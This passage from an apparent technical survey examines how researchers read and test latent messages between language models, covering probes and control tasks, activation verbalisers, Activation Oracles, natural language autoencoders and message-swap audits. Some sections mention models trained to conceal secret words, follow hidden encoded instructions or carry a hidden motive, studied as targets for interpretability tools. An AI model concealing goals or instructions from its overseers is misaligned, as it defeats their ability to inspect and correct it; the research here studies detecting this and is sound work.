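Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. The labels are arbitrary, so the probe has to memorise them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting measure:

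selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation it reads.

Control tasks with random labels also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy on such a task is pure memorisation, because each word has one fixed label, whereas in real text a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This small gap contradicted the paper's other evidence that the probe was selective. A hidden state usually identifies its word, so a strong enough probe or decoder can learn any label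 assigned to that word.

A more useful control targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would lead a model to the right answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well just by estimating a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. It scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 for guessing). All 50 of the main probes scored higher than their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

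Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is in the message, not that the receiver uses it. The probe's direction *w* comes from the researcher's labels, while the receiver processes the message with its own fixed weights. If those weights reduce the component along *w* to almost nothing, the receiver's output will be the same with or without that component, even though the probe can predict the keypad perfectly. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present, because a weighted sum misses properties such as whether two bits differ.

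### Four agents and a few bits

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examined a system of four agents that pass on hidden states instead of text. The agents worked on mathematics, multiple-choice science questions and programming. Their hidden states were almost perfectly linearly separable by type of task, and the agent that produced a state could be identified from it with near-perfect accuracy.

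A classifier can identify the task type or an agent's role from hidden states even if the agents haven't communicated, because programming problems and science questions use different words, and agents with different roles normally have different instructions in their prompts. In *TRINITY* (2025), a small model decides which larger model should work on a problem. A linear classifier identified the task type from the small model's hidden states with an accuracy of 1.000. It predicted which larger model the system would choose with an accuracy of only 0.713, even though the system uses the states to make that choice. How easily a classifier can decode a property is therefore a poor guide to how much the property matters.

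These properties also contain very little information. Telling three kinds of task apart takes 1.6 bits, and telling four roles apart takes 2. A probe could therefore identify the task and the role from a message that had lost every detail of the question.

The states also predicted whether the answer was correct, most strongly in the middle layers. However, the signal was equally present in agents working alone, so it comes from the underlying model and not from collaboration. Without this comparison, which serves as a control task, the probe's success could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the agents were passing one another information about how well they were doing.

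The agents' states were highly redundant, and most of the available space was effectively unused. The study concludes that the apparent richness of latent communication reflects the geometry of the base model. This seems right for task, role and correctness, but the messages could still carry specific details despite the unused space, since a single 16-bit number can hold a four-digit door code.

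### A slow model advising a fast one

*The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies messages between two models that play video games together. The receiver, MiniCPM-o 4.5, is fast and chooses an action about 15 times a second. The sender, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, is slower and takes about 1.5 seconds to reason about the state of play. An adapter with 33 million parameters turns the sender's hidden states at its last eight positions into eight soft tokens, which the receiver reads until the next message arrives. Li and Shi trained only the adapter, with the goal of making the receiver choose the same actions as when it reads the sender's advice as text.

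Li and Shi then compared eight messages from each of seven Atari games by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Soft tokens had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.89 when they came from the same game and 0.04 to 0.25 when they came from different games. After averaging each message into one vector, they found similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 within a game. They conclude that most of the variance encodes which game the system is playing, leaving only 3 to 8 percent for the current situation.

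That percentage makes the differences look smaller than they are. The distance between two vectors of equal length, as a share of that length, is √(2(1 − cos)), which is 24 percent at a similarity of 0.97 and 40 percent at 0.92. Averaging the eight tokens first may also have cancelled some differences. The part that all messages in a game share gives the fast model no new information after the first message, so any new information about ghosts or obstacles must be in the remainder. Li and Shi also seem to have trained the adapter separately for each game. If so, some of the contrast between games may come from the adapters rather than from what the slow model sent.

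The soft tokens do not resemble word embeddings. They are about 44 times as long as a typical word embedding, and their similarity to the nearest one is at most 0.09. The nearest embeddings are mostly those of rare characters and fragments of code. The fast model still responds to the soft tokens. Li and Shi replaced the eight tokens with zeros or with random vectors of the same length and compared the game scores.

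| Game | Trained message | Zeros | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 608 | 0 | 8 |
| Seaquest | 100 | 28 | 5 |
| MsPacman | 666 | 408 | 410 |
| Enduro | 7.8 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Q*bert | 123 | 63 | 117 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0 | 148 | 90 |
| River Raid | 360 | 1,013 | 1,003 |

The learned vectors clearly helped in the first three games and hurt in the last two. In a driving simulator, replacing them made no difference. Li and Shi found that the message helped in the games where the slow model's written advice also helped, which is expected given how they trained the adapter.

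However, the replacements don't show whether the fast model used the changing part of the message. In RoadRunner, the fast model on its own does nothing and scores zero, even as its pursuer closes in, so a message that constantly pushed it to run right might be enough to score. Testing this would require replacing the message with one from another moment of the same game, which Li and Shi did not try.

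### Reading vectors with a language model

Since looking up the nearest word fails on such vectors, other methods use a language model, the decoder, to put their content into words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main early ones. One of them, Patchscopes (2024), takes the hidden state of one token in the model under study (the target) and inserts it into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", which the decoder completes. This needs no training if the target and decoder are the same model. The usual test inserts the hidden state at each decoder layer in turn and counts a success if any output contains the answer, so a 32-layer decoder gets 32 attempts.

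LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the decoder on examples from conversations in which the target has hidden instructions, such as talking like a pirate. The decoder receives the target's hidden states at all positions and learns to answer questions such as what tone the assistant is using. Such a decoder is itself the receiver of a latent message, so its performance is evidence about what that particular receiver can extract.

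Li and colleagues doubted that the decoders' answers came from the vectors. They asked questions such as which currency a country uses, and compared the decoders with an ordinary model given the original text but no vectors. With Llama-3.1-8B, the LatentQA decoder and the text-only model each answered 64 percent correctly on average, and Patchscopes answered 38 percent. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model answered 68 percent correctly, LatentQA 61 percent and Patchscopes 27 percent. A decoder needs to recover only the country's name from the vectors to answer such a question, because it learned the currency in training.

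They also carried out this shortcut explicitly. They trained one model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from hidden states, and an ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. The average was again 64 percent.

Li and colleagues tested the decoder on facts that only the target model had been trained on. They trained the target on biographies of invented people, then gave the decoder its hidden states for prompts about them. When the attributes matched the stereotypes for the names, the LatentQA decoder got the country of origin right 72 percent of the time. After they shuffled the attributes among the people and retrained the target, its accuracy fell to 3 percent, and its answers agreed better with the original, stereotyped attributes than with those the target had learned. With made-up names and made-up attributes, both methods scored zero on all six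 attributes.

A decoder can also report facts that are not in the vectors it reads. When Li and colleagues taught the made-up biographies to the decoder alone, the LatentQA version gave the right attribute in 12 to 45 percent of cases, though the target model had never learned it. Some of these correct answers were probably luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

If a decoder can reconstruct the source input from a message, then the message contains that input. This is enough for a test of presence, but it doesn't show what the sender concluded from the input. The decoder's own knowledge is a problem for both kinds of claim. If a decoder answers "dollar", for example, it may have supplied the currency itself after only "United States" survived compression.

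Li and colleagues call for testing decoders with questions that depend on knowledge only the target has, or that the target and decoder would answer differently. If the decoder's answer changes to match the target's when it receives the vectors, the decoder is probably using information from them.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to turn LatentQA into a general-purpose tool. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the target with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the vectors came from, one placeholder token per vector and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the system adds each vector *v*ᵢ to the hidden state *h*ᵢ at its placeholder:

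*h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ + ‖*h*ᵢ‖ · *v*ᵢ/‖*v*ᵢ‖

The scaling gives every vector, whichever layer it comes from, the same length as the state it joins, but this removes any information in the vector's original length.

The oracle trains on about a million examples. In more than half, it receives the vectors for 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and must predict the tokens just before or after them. The rest are LatentQA questions and yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive. For Qwen3-8B, training took 10 hours on one high-end GPU.

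Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on secrets that appear nowhere in the text. They used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle, which had not been trained on vectors from such a model, named the word in 21 percent of cases, against 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In a test with hidden, encoded instructions, it scored 59 percent against 52. Prompting the model to finish the sentence "The secret is" worked better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

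Karvonen and colleagues also answered the objection from Li and colleagues, using their own version of the shuffled biographies. The oracle had trained only on the original model, so it couldn't have learned the invented facts in training. Accuracy for open models rose from about 5 percent without training to about 14 percent with it, and reached 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle therefore conveys some information that is only in the target model, though most of its answers were still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues add that the facts may be only weakly encoded, since the fine-tuned models themselves answered open questions with over 80 percent accuracy but yes-or-no versions at close to chance.

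The oracles are not trained to express uncertainty and often answer when their confidence is low. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found that 49.4 percent of the answers about one model's reasoning were vague or generic. They also collected 54 neutral passages, such as "That means we only need to", that the target model had written both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary fact, so only the hidden states differed. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions of 53 passages, and it never identified the missing fact.

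In a larger test, the researchers selected about 2,300 moments when the target was about to change its approach and asked the oracle why. About 10 percent of the answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed those that a model could give from the preceding text alone, about 5 percent remained. On questions about topics censored in China, an oracle given no vectors sometimes revealed more than one given vectors. The workshop version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running every such test without vectors as a standard check. The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. For example, when the researchers pushed the target slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

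Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute some of the poor results to how researchers grade the answers. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On one test of whether the target was giving in to a user's opinion, an oracle was 50 percent accurate, but its AUC, based on its scores for "Yes" and "No", was 0.83. Those scores therefore contained information that its one-word answers left out. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUC of only 0.60 for their own version of the task.

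Bauer and colleagues raised the overall score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance, by using better training questions and vectors from several layers. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. They also suggest asking ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight agree. This raised accuracy on secret words from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but left only 19.4 percent of cases with an answer.

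### Descriptions scored by reconstruction

Activation Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody knows the full contents of a hidden state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by training two copies of the target together. One, the verbaliser AV, turns a hidden state *h* into a text *z*. The other, the reconstructor AR, has to recover the hidden state from that text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the loss as

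L = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², where *z* is sampled from AV(*h*)

In one test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. With these descriptions, it succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with under 3 percent with other tools. But the descriptions sometimes include details that were never in the text, such as a phrase about a white jacket. Anthropic recommends reading them for themes and confirming important claims by other means.

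The loss helps explain the invented claims, since it rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, true or not. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by comparing scores for different descriptions of a hidden state. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other states in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than fluent versions with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A description can therefore single out one hidden state from many and still be wrong about it, a distinction that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes in its title.

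Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that during training the descriptions become better at predicting the target's behaviour but include more unsupported details. They also identify a weakness in the squared-error loss: the reconstructor's best guess is the average of all the hidden states that fit a description, so training does not distinguish between two descriptions that fit quite different sets of states with the same average. Their proposed replacement models the whole set of compatible states.

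Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims directly. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they did it only for the last 50 steps, which made the claims substantially more accurate. They also found that with longer training, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a math problem even as reconstruction kept improving, perhaps because copying the surrounding text helps the reconstructor more.

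In their experiment most relevant to latent messages, they asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group, a book's historical period or an essayist's native language from either the document itself or descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states for that document. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings tested. The hidden states must have contained information about the writer that the model did not report from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, could infer far more from the text alone, so the evidence was already in the document and the processing made it easier to use.

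### What injectivity guarantees after compression

All these decoders lose something, yet in theory a hidden state determines the entire prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof, which the first section mentioned, starts from two different prompts *s* and *s*′ and the squared distance between their last-token states, as a function of the model's weights *θ*:

*D*(*θ*) = ‖*r*(*s*; *θ*) − *r*(*s*′; *θ*)‖²

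In a standard transformer, the difference between two prompts' hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights, which is an especially strong kind of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different states, for instance by making an attention head attend to the first token where they differ. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that this remains true after gradient descent. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

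The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but actual models round theirs. A hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶⁰ possible values. Once prompts reach 2,380 tokens, there are more possible prompts than values, so some prompts must share a state. At 4 bits per number, this happens at 595 tokens. Most of those prompts are gibberish, so ordinary texts need not collide. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no exact collisions in Llama and Qwen models, but the distance between the closest prompts' states shrank substantially with longer contexts and with aggressive rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues also say that rounding can break the guarantee.

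Other kinds of compression preserve the formal guarantee that a hidden state identifies its prompt, but make it nearly useless. For example, the hidden states for any finite list of prompts can each be projected onto a single random direction, which reduces each state to one number. Two different states would give the same number only if the line between them were exactly perpendicular to that direction, which has probability zero. The number therefore still identifies the prompt, provided it has unlimited precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the model's next-word probabilities, which in theory also determine all the preceding text.

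The theorem also applies to a compressor's output. The last memory vector in ICAE is the final hidden state of a prompt that ends in memory tokens, so in exact arithmetic it should differ for every text. ICAE's receiver still reproduced almost none of the random text word for word. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find an inversion function in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues' inversion algorithm needs the hidden state at every position, so it fails if positions are deleted, even when the last state is still unique.

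What a probe or text decoder can recover after compression depends on how the information was spread across token positions. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the hidden states of up to several hundred neighbouring tokens before describing them. Averaging over *w* positions reduces a feature found at only one of them to 1/*w* of its strength, while unrelated content that varies independently between positions shrinks only to about 1/√*w*. Relative to that background, the feature becomes about √*w* times weaker. A feature found at every position keeps its full strength, so it becomes about √*w* times stronger relative to the background.

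The results fit this pattern. Descriptions mentioned a secret word mainly at the start of the target's reply, and did so less as the averaging window grew. Signs that the target had made something up extended over a whole passage, and became easier to detect as the window grew, until it was longer than the passage. A door code occupies a few positions, so averaging would make it harder to read, as it did with the secret word.

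### Readers that get more than the receiver, or less

Qwen3-8B's hidden states contained more information about the writer's age than the model's answers did when it was asked. A receiver with the same weights might also leave that information unused, although a decoder can extract it. Knowing what a state contains may not help predict behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods for reading hidden states, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

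An outside decoder can also recover far less than the receiver does. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's hidden states, and it answered between 0 and 20 percent of questions correctly, depending on the topic. Llama answered 41 to 84 percent correctly when decoding its own states. Someone who had only Ministral's results would have thought the vectors held almost no information. Compressed messages are even harder to decode from outside, because a receiver and its adapter may have trained together on a code that no general-purpose decoder has seen. The Latent Bridge's soft tokens don't resemble any words, yet they raised the score in RoadRunner from zero to 608.

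## Swapping messages to test what the receiver uses

To find out what the receiver uses, researchers change only the message and keep the receiver and its question fixed. Researchers who train agents to communicate from scratch adopted this kind of test years before anyone passed caches between language models.

### Signalling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means some message changes how the other agent behaves. A probe on a latent message measures only signalling. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that a receiver can ignore even very informative messages.

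Lowe and colleagues produced signalling without listening in pairs of small networks. They trained the networks to play games in which both players see a table of payoffs, exchange symbols and then act at the same time. They measured signalling as the mutual information between a player's symbol and its own next action, which was 0.202 in games with two actions. They then trained new pairs and replaced every symbol with a random one before the other player saw it. The measure was still 0.198, even though the other player could learn nothing from the random symbols. It stayed high because one network produced both the symbol and the action, using mostly the same layers for each. With separate networks, the measure fell to 0.028.

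In the normal games, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other player's choice in 89 percent of the two-action games and nearly all of the eight-action games. Players could already roughly predict each other's actions from the payoff table, so the symbol was redundant. A message can be redundant in much the same way when the receiver has its own copy of a mathematics problem.

To measure listening, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare what the listener does with what it would have done after other messages:

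influence(*m*) = KL(*p*(*a*|*m*, *s*) ‖ *p*(*a*|*s*)), where *p*(*a*|*s*) = Σ_m̃ *p*(*a*|*m̃*, *s*) *p*(*m̃*|*s*)

Here *a* is the listener's action, *s* is everything else it knows, and the sum runs over the messages *m̃* the sender might have sent. If "left" and "right" are equally likely and the listener always obeys, each message has an influence of one bit. If the listener ignores them, the influence is zero. The average influence over messages equals the mutual information between message and action in that situation.

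The situation *s* has to stay fixed. Lowe and colleagues describe a listener whose partner truthfully announces a move and who always plays the best reply to it. With random payoffs, each action is the best reply to any given move about half the time. Pooling all the games would therefore show no link between message and action, even though the listener depends on every message.

A message can influence a listener without helping it, since a listener can follow a wrong message as readily as a right one. Jaques and colleagues found that the agents most influenced by messages earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.34 in their two games. But those agents had learned from their own rewards and could learn to ignore bad messages. A frozen language model that receives another model's vectors has had no such training.

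### Ways to replace a message

Studies of language models usually score accuracy. Let *Y*(*x*, *m*) be 1 if the receiver answers question *x* correctly with message *m*, and 0 otherwise. Write *m*_x for the matched message, *m*_π(x) for a mismatched one and ∅ for no message. Averages over questions give the two main quantities:

system gain = E[*Y*(*x*, *m*_x)] − E[*Y*(*x*, ∅)]

pairing effect = E[*Y*(*x*, *m*_x)] − E[*Y*(*x*, *m*_π(x))]

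Removing the message shows how often the receiver would have been right without it, but not why the message helped, because any message also adds positions to attend to, vocabulary from the task and hints about the format of the answer.

A mismatched message supplies all of those but belongs to another question. A convenient way to make mismatched messages is to reshuffle a batch so that no question keeps its own. The receiver then gets exactly the same set of messages as before, so malformed vectors or unusual statistics cannot explain a drop in accuracy. The two quantities differ by the effect of a mismatched message compared with none:

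system gain = (E[*Y*(*x*, *m*_π(x))] − E[*Y*(*x*, ∅)]) + pairing effect

Zeroing a message sets every number in it to zero but keeps its positions. The aim is to remove only the content, but the zeros still affect the receiver. A zero key has a dot product of zero with every query, and because e⁰ = 1, the softmax still gives that position a share of the attention. The zero value adds nothing to the output, so the position only takes weight away from whatever else the receiver attends to. Lowe and colleagues warned that a network may fail when its messages are all zeros, even if the real ones never contained anything useful.

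Replacing the real vectors with random numbers that have the same mean and spread tests whether the general scale of a message is enough. The random numbers usually ruin the output, as noise did with StateBridge. This confirms that the receiver's computation depends on those positions, but it also makes random numbers a poor baseline.

The receiver can also write a message to itself, through the same interface and with the same amount of computation. If this message works as well as the sender's, the benefit came from extra processing of the question, and the system didn't need a second agent.

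The pairing effect has its own weakness, because a mismatched message can mislead the receiver. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Two agents each read one of the two facts needed to answer a science question with eight options, and they exchanged messages of four vectors. The receiver answered 72.6 percent of questions correctly without a message, 80.8 percent with matched messages and 46.8 percent with mismatched ones. The pairing effect of 34.0 points is over four times the system gain of 8.2, because most of it comes from the wrong message lowering accuracy. A large pairing effect is therefore good evidence that the receiver uses the message's content, but it can greatly overstate how much that content helps.

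### Splitting a 15-point gain

Zhang and Emu applied these comparisons to LatentMAS, in which copies of one model pass on their whole caches. They ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with 40 latent steps. They tested each question with four mismatched messages of similar length from the same benchmark and averaged the results. ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions, and MATH-500 contains competition math problems. The effects below are in percentage points.

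| Benchmark and model | Questions × runs | System gain | Mismatched minus none | Pairing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

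On MATH-500, the message helped Qwen3-4B solve nine more of the 60 problems. A message about a different problem produced five of those nine gains on average, and the right content accounts for the other four. With Qwen3-8B, a mismatched message produced about four fifths of the gain.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's system gain of −1.00 points combines a loss of 6.17 points with a mismatched message and a recovery of 5.17 with the matching one, so the small total doesn't mean that the message had no effect. The loss could mean that any relayed cache disturbs this receiver, or that caches about other problems mislead it. The decomposition can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict lower accuracy with a mismatched message.

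The comparison with self-generated messages was mixed. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did 2.00 points worse with the sender's message than with its own, so the content was useful but didn't need to come from a second agent. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B did 6.67 points better with the sender's message, and Qwen3-8B did 10.00 points better. Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can help even when the pairing effect is small.

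The Qwen3-8B result is hard to accept as it stands. The sender's message also beat no message by exactly 10.00 points, so the receiver's own message about the right problem didn't raise the score overall, while the sender's messages about wrong problems raised it by 8.13 points. It isn't clear what kind of communication would produce that pattern. Ten points here is four problems in a single run, so chance could account for much of it.

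The confidence intervals are wide throughout. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the 95 percent interval for the pairing effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, and for Qwen3-8B it includes zero. Zhang and Emu had set one point as the size below which an effect would be negligible, and none of the intervals they plot for GSM8K and MATH-500 lies entirely within one point of zero. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing the Qwen3-4B interval to one point either side would take around 2,200 problems, and MATH-500 has only 500. Repeated runs would help somewhat. The study establishes that similar system gains can have quite different make-ups, but its estimates of the individual parts are rough.

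### Facts that only the sender has

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) audited the same system in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, with 500 questions per condition. Their first task was one that the receiver cannot do alone. The sender reads four made-up facts, each pairing a name such as "invyqqz" with a signal word such as "zevrlel". The receiver sees one signal word and four names, and must choose the matching name. All the strings are new for every question.

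Over three runs, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly with the matched message. As a baseline, Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four facts of the same form that could not answer the question, and passed on the resulting cache instead. Accuracy fell to between 23 and 25 percent, about chance for four options. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's phi-4 gave similar results. Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only 84 to 86 percent with the matched message, although it answered almost every question correctly when it had the facts as text, so for this model the relay lost some information.

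Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to 11 percent with mismatched messages, well below guessing. It chose the option that was correct for the other question in about 64 percent of cases, compared with 21 to 23 percent when the message held irrelevant facts, which is hard to explain unless it read the message. Mismatched messages therefore inflate the 89-point pairing effect, as they did in the experiment by Gazzaev and colleagues. The 76-point difference between relevant and irrelevant facts is a better estimate of how much the content helped.

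The receiver relied on a mismatched cache only when it had no better source of information. When Cheng and colleagues gave it a mismatched cache but put the correct facts in its prompt as text, it answered every question correctly.

Because a list of invented strings is unusual input, they repeated the test with the facts written as a short paragraph. The matched message again gave 100 percent, and the baselines fell to around 5 percent. Four fifths of the outputs contained no readable answer when the facts were irrelevant, whereas nearly all outputs were readable but most were wrong when the messages were mismatched.

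### Benchmarks the receiver can solve alone

The second half of the audit used ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver has the whole question. Cheng and colleagues wanted to show that the pairing effect there is small. Failing to find an effect would not show this, because with too few questions they could miss even a large one.

In an equivalence test, the researcher has to show that an effect is negligible, rather than that it exists. The researcher fixes a margin *δ* in advance and tries to reject both the hypothesis that the effect is −*δ* or lower and the hypothesis that it is +*δ* or higher. If the data reject both, the researcher concludes that the effect lies between −*δ* and +*δ*. At the usual 5 percent level, this is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval falls within that range.

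For example, Qwen3-8B answered the same 500 medical exam questions from MedQA in five runs. Accuracy with matched messages minus accuracy with mismatched ones was +1.2, −2.0, +2.4, −1.0 and +1.4 points. The mean difference is 0.40 points, with a standard error of 0.82. For five runs, the t multiplier is 2.13, so the 90% confidence interval is 0.40 ± 1.74, or −1.34 to +2.14. This interval lies within the equivalence margin of ±2.8 points, so the test establishes that accuracy with matched and mismatched messages is equivalent within that margin.

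| Model and benchmark | Matched (%) | Mismatched (%) | Pairing effect | 90% interval | No message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.8 | 89.2 | +1.52 | +1.08 to +1.96 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 88.3 | 88.1 | +0.20 | −1.19 to +1.59 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.7 | 93.7 | 0.00 | −0.98 to +0.98 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 97.0 | −0.36 | −1.08 to +0.36 | 96.6 |
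| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 75.2 | 74.8 | +0.40 | −1.34 to +2.14 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.0 | −0.44 | −1.06 to +0.18 | – |
| Qwen3-14B, ARC-Challenge | 96.4 | 96.4 | −0.04 | −0.66 to +0.58 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, GSM8K | 79.2 | 80.3 | −1.12 | −2.55 to +0.31 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, ARC-Challenge | 13.4 | 14.3 | −0.88 | −2.74 to +0.98 | – |

All seven Qwen3 results passed. The two for Mistral-Nemo did not, even though their intervals lie inside the margin, because Cheng and colleagues used a stricter threshold to allow for testing several hypotheses at once. (Its scores on ARC-Challenge are below chance because most of its outputs had no readable answer.)

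The one clear pairing effect, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, agrees with Zhang and Emu's smaller audit. In Cheng and colleagues' figures, the system gain of −1.60 is the sum of −3.12 from a mismatched message and +1.52 from pairing. Zhang and Emu's gain of −1.00 splits into the same two parts with the same signs, but both parts are larger in magnitude. With this model, the message's content seems to offset part of the harm the relay causes.

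The bound's significance depends on the margin. Cheng and colleagues used 2.8, the average gain over text that LatentMAS reports, and treated it as percentage points. In points, that gain was only about 1.5, and only four of the seven Qwen3 intervals would fit within a margin of that size. The LatentMAS comparison was also with text, which can convey content too, so the reported gain and the pairing effect measure different things. It's safer to conclude that pairing was worth at most about two points on these benchmarks than that the audit refutes the reported gain.

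The intervals also reflect only the receiver's random choice of words, because every run used the same 500 questions and the same messages. When Cheng and colleagues resampled the questions as well, a 95 percent interval for MedQA ran from −1.64 to +2.36, which is still inside the margin. The GSM8K questions came from the training set, which Qwen may have memorised, and that would make any message less necessary. But on 500 questions from the official test set, the pairing effect for Qwen3-8B was −0.64 points, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the result.

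### What zeroing a message measures

On MedQA, the receiver, Qwen3-8B, scored 75.2 percent with the matched message and 60.5 percent with a zeroed one. With a message about a different patient, it scored only 0.4 points lower than with the matched message. The 14.7-point gap between the matched and zeroed messages is therefore weak evidence that the receiver used the sender's medical reasoning.

The receiver scored 64.2 percent without any message, which splits the 14.7 points further. Zeroing the cache lowered the score 3.7 points below that baseline. Receiving a message, even one about the wrong question, raised it 10.6 points above the baseline, and receiving the right message added another 0.4.

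Much of the 10.6-point gain may come from more outputs having a readable answer. Without a message, 554 of the 2,500 outputs had no readable answer and counted as wrong, compared with 34 with the matched message. Among readable answers, the receiver was right about 82 percent of the time without a message and 76 percent with one. That comparison isn't quite fair, since the receiver may fail to finish mainly on hard questions, but it gives little reason to think that the message made the receiver better at medicine.

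Zeroing the cache is an erratic control in other models. Mistral-Nemo solved about 1 percent of GSM8K problems with a zeroed cache and about 80 percent with either a matched or a mismatched one. For Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, zeroing the cache raised accuracy from 88.3 to 95.8 percent, the same as with no message, because any real cache lowered accuracy in this setting. Random vectors with matched statistics reduced every model's accuracy to 2 percent or less on every benchmark.

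### Three systems under one test

Cheng and colleagues also gave the made-up facts to two other systems, Cache-to-Cache and KVComm, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver in both. Cache-to-Cache uses a trained adapter to merge a different model's cache into the receiver's own.

Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, send the keys and values of selected layers only. The sender reads a text and the receiver reads a question about it. Both must be the same model or fine-tuned versions of one, so that their layers correspond. To choose layers, the system processes a calibration example and measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the text in each layer. It rescales these amounts to run from 0 to 1 and combines the result, *A*_l for layer *l*, with a bell curve around a chosen depth *μ*:

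*S*_l = *αA*_l + (1 − *α*) exp(−(*l* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²)

The curve favours middle layers, which Shi and colleagues expect to hold the most transferable meaning. The system sends the keys and values from the highest-scoring layers, and the receiver puts them in front of its own. In the remaining layers, the receiver can attend only to the question. One calibration example was enough for a stable choice of layers.

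The next table gives the percentage of correct answers in Cheng and colleagues' test, averaged over three runs of 500 questions.

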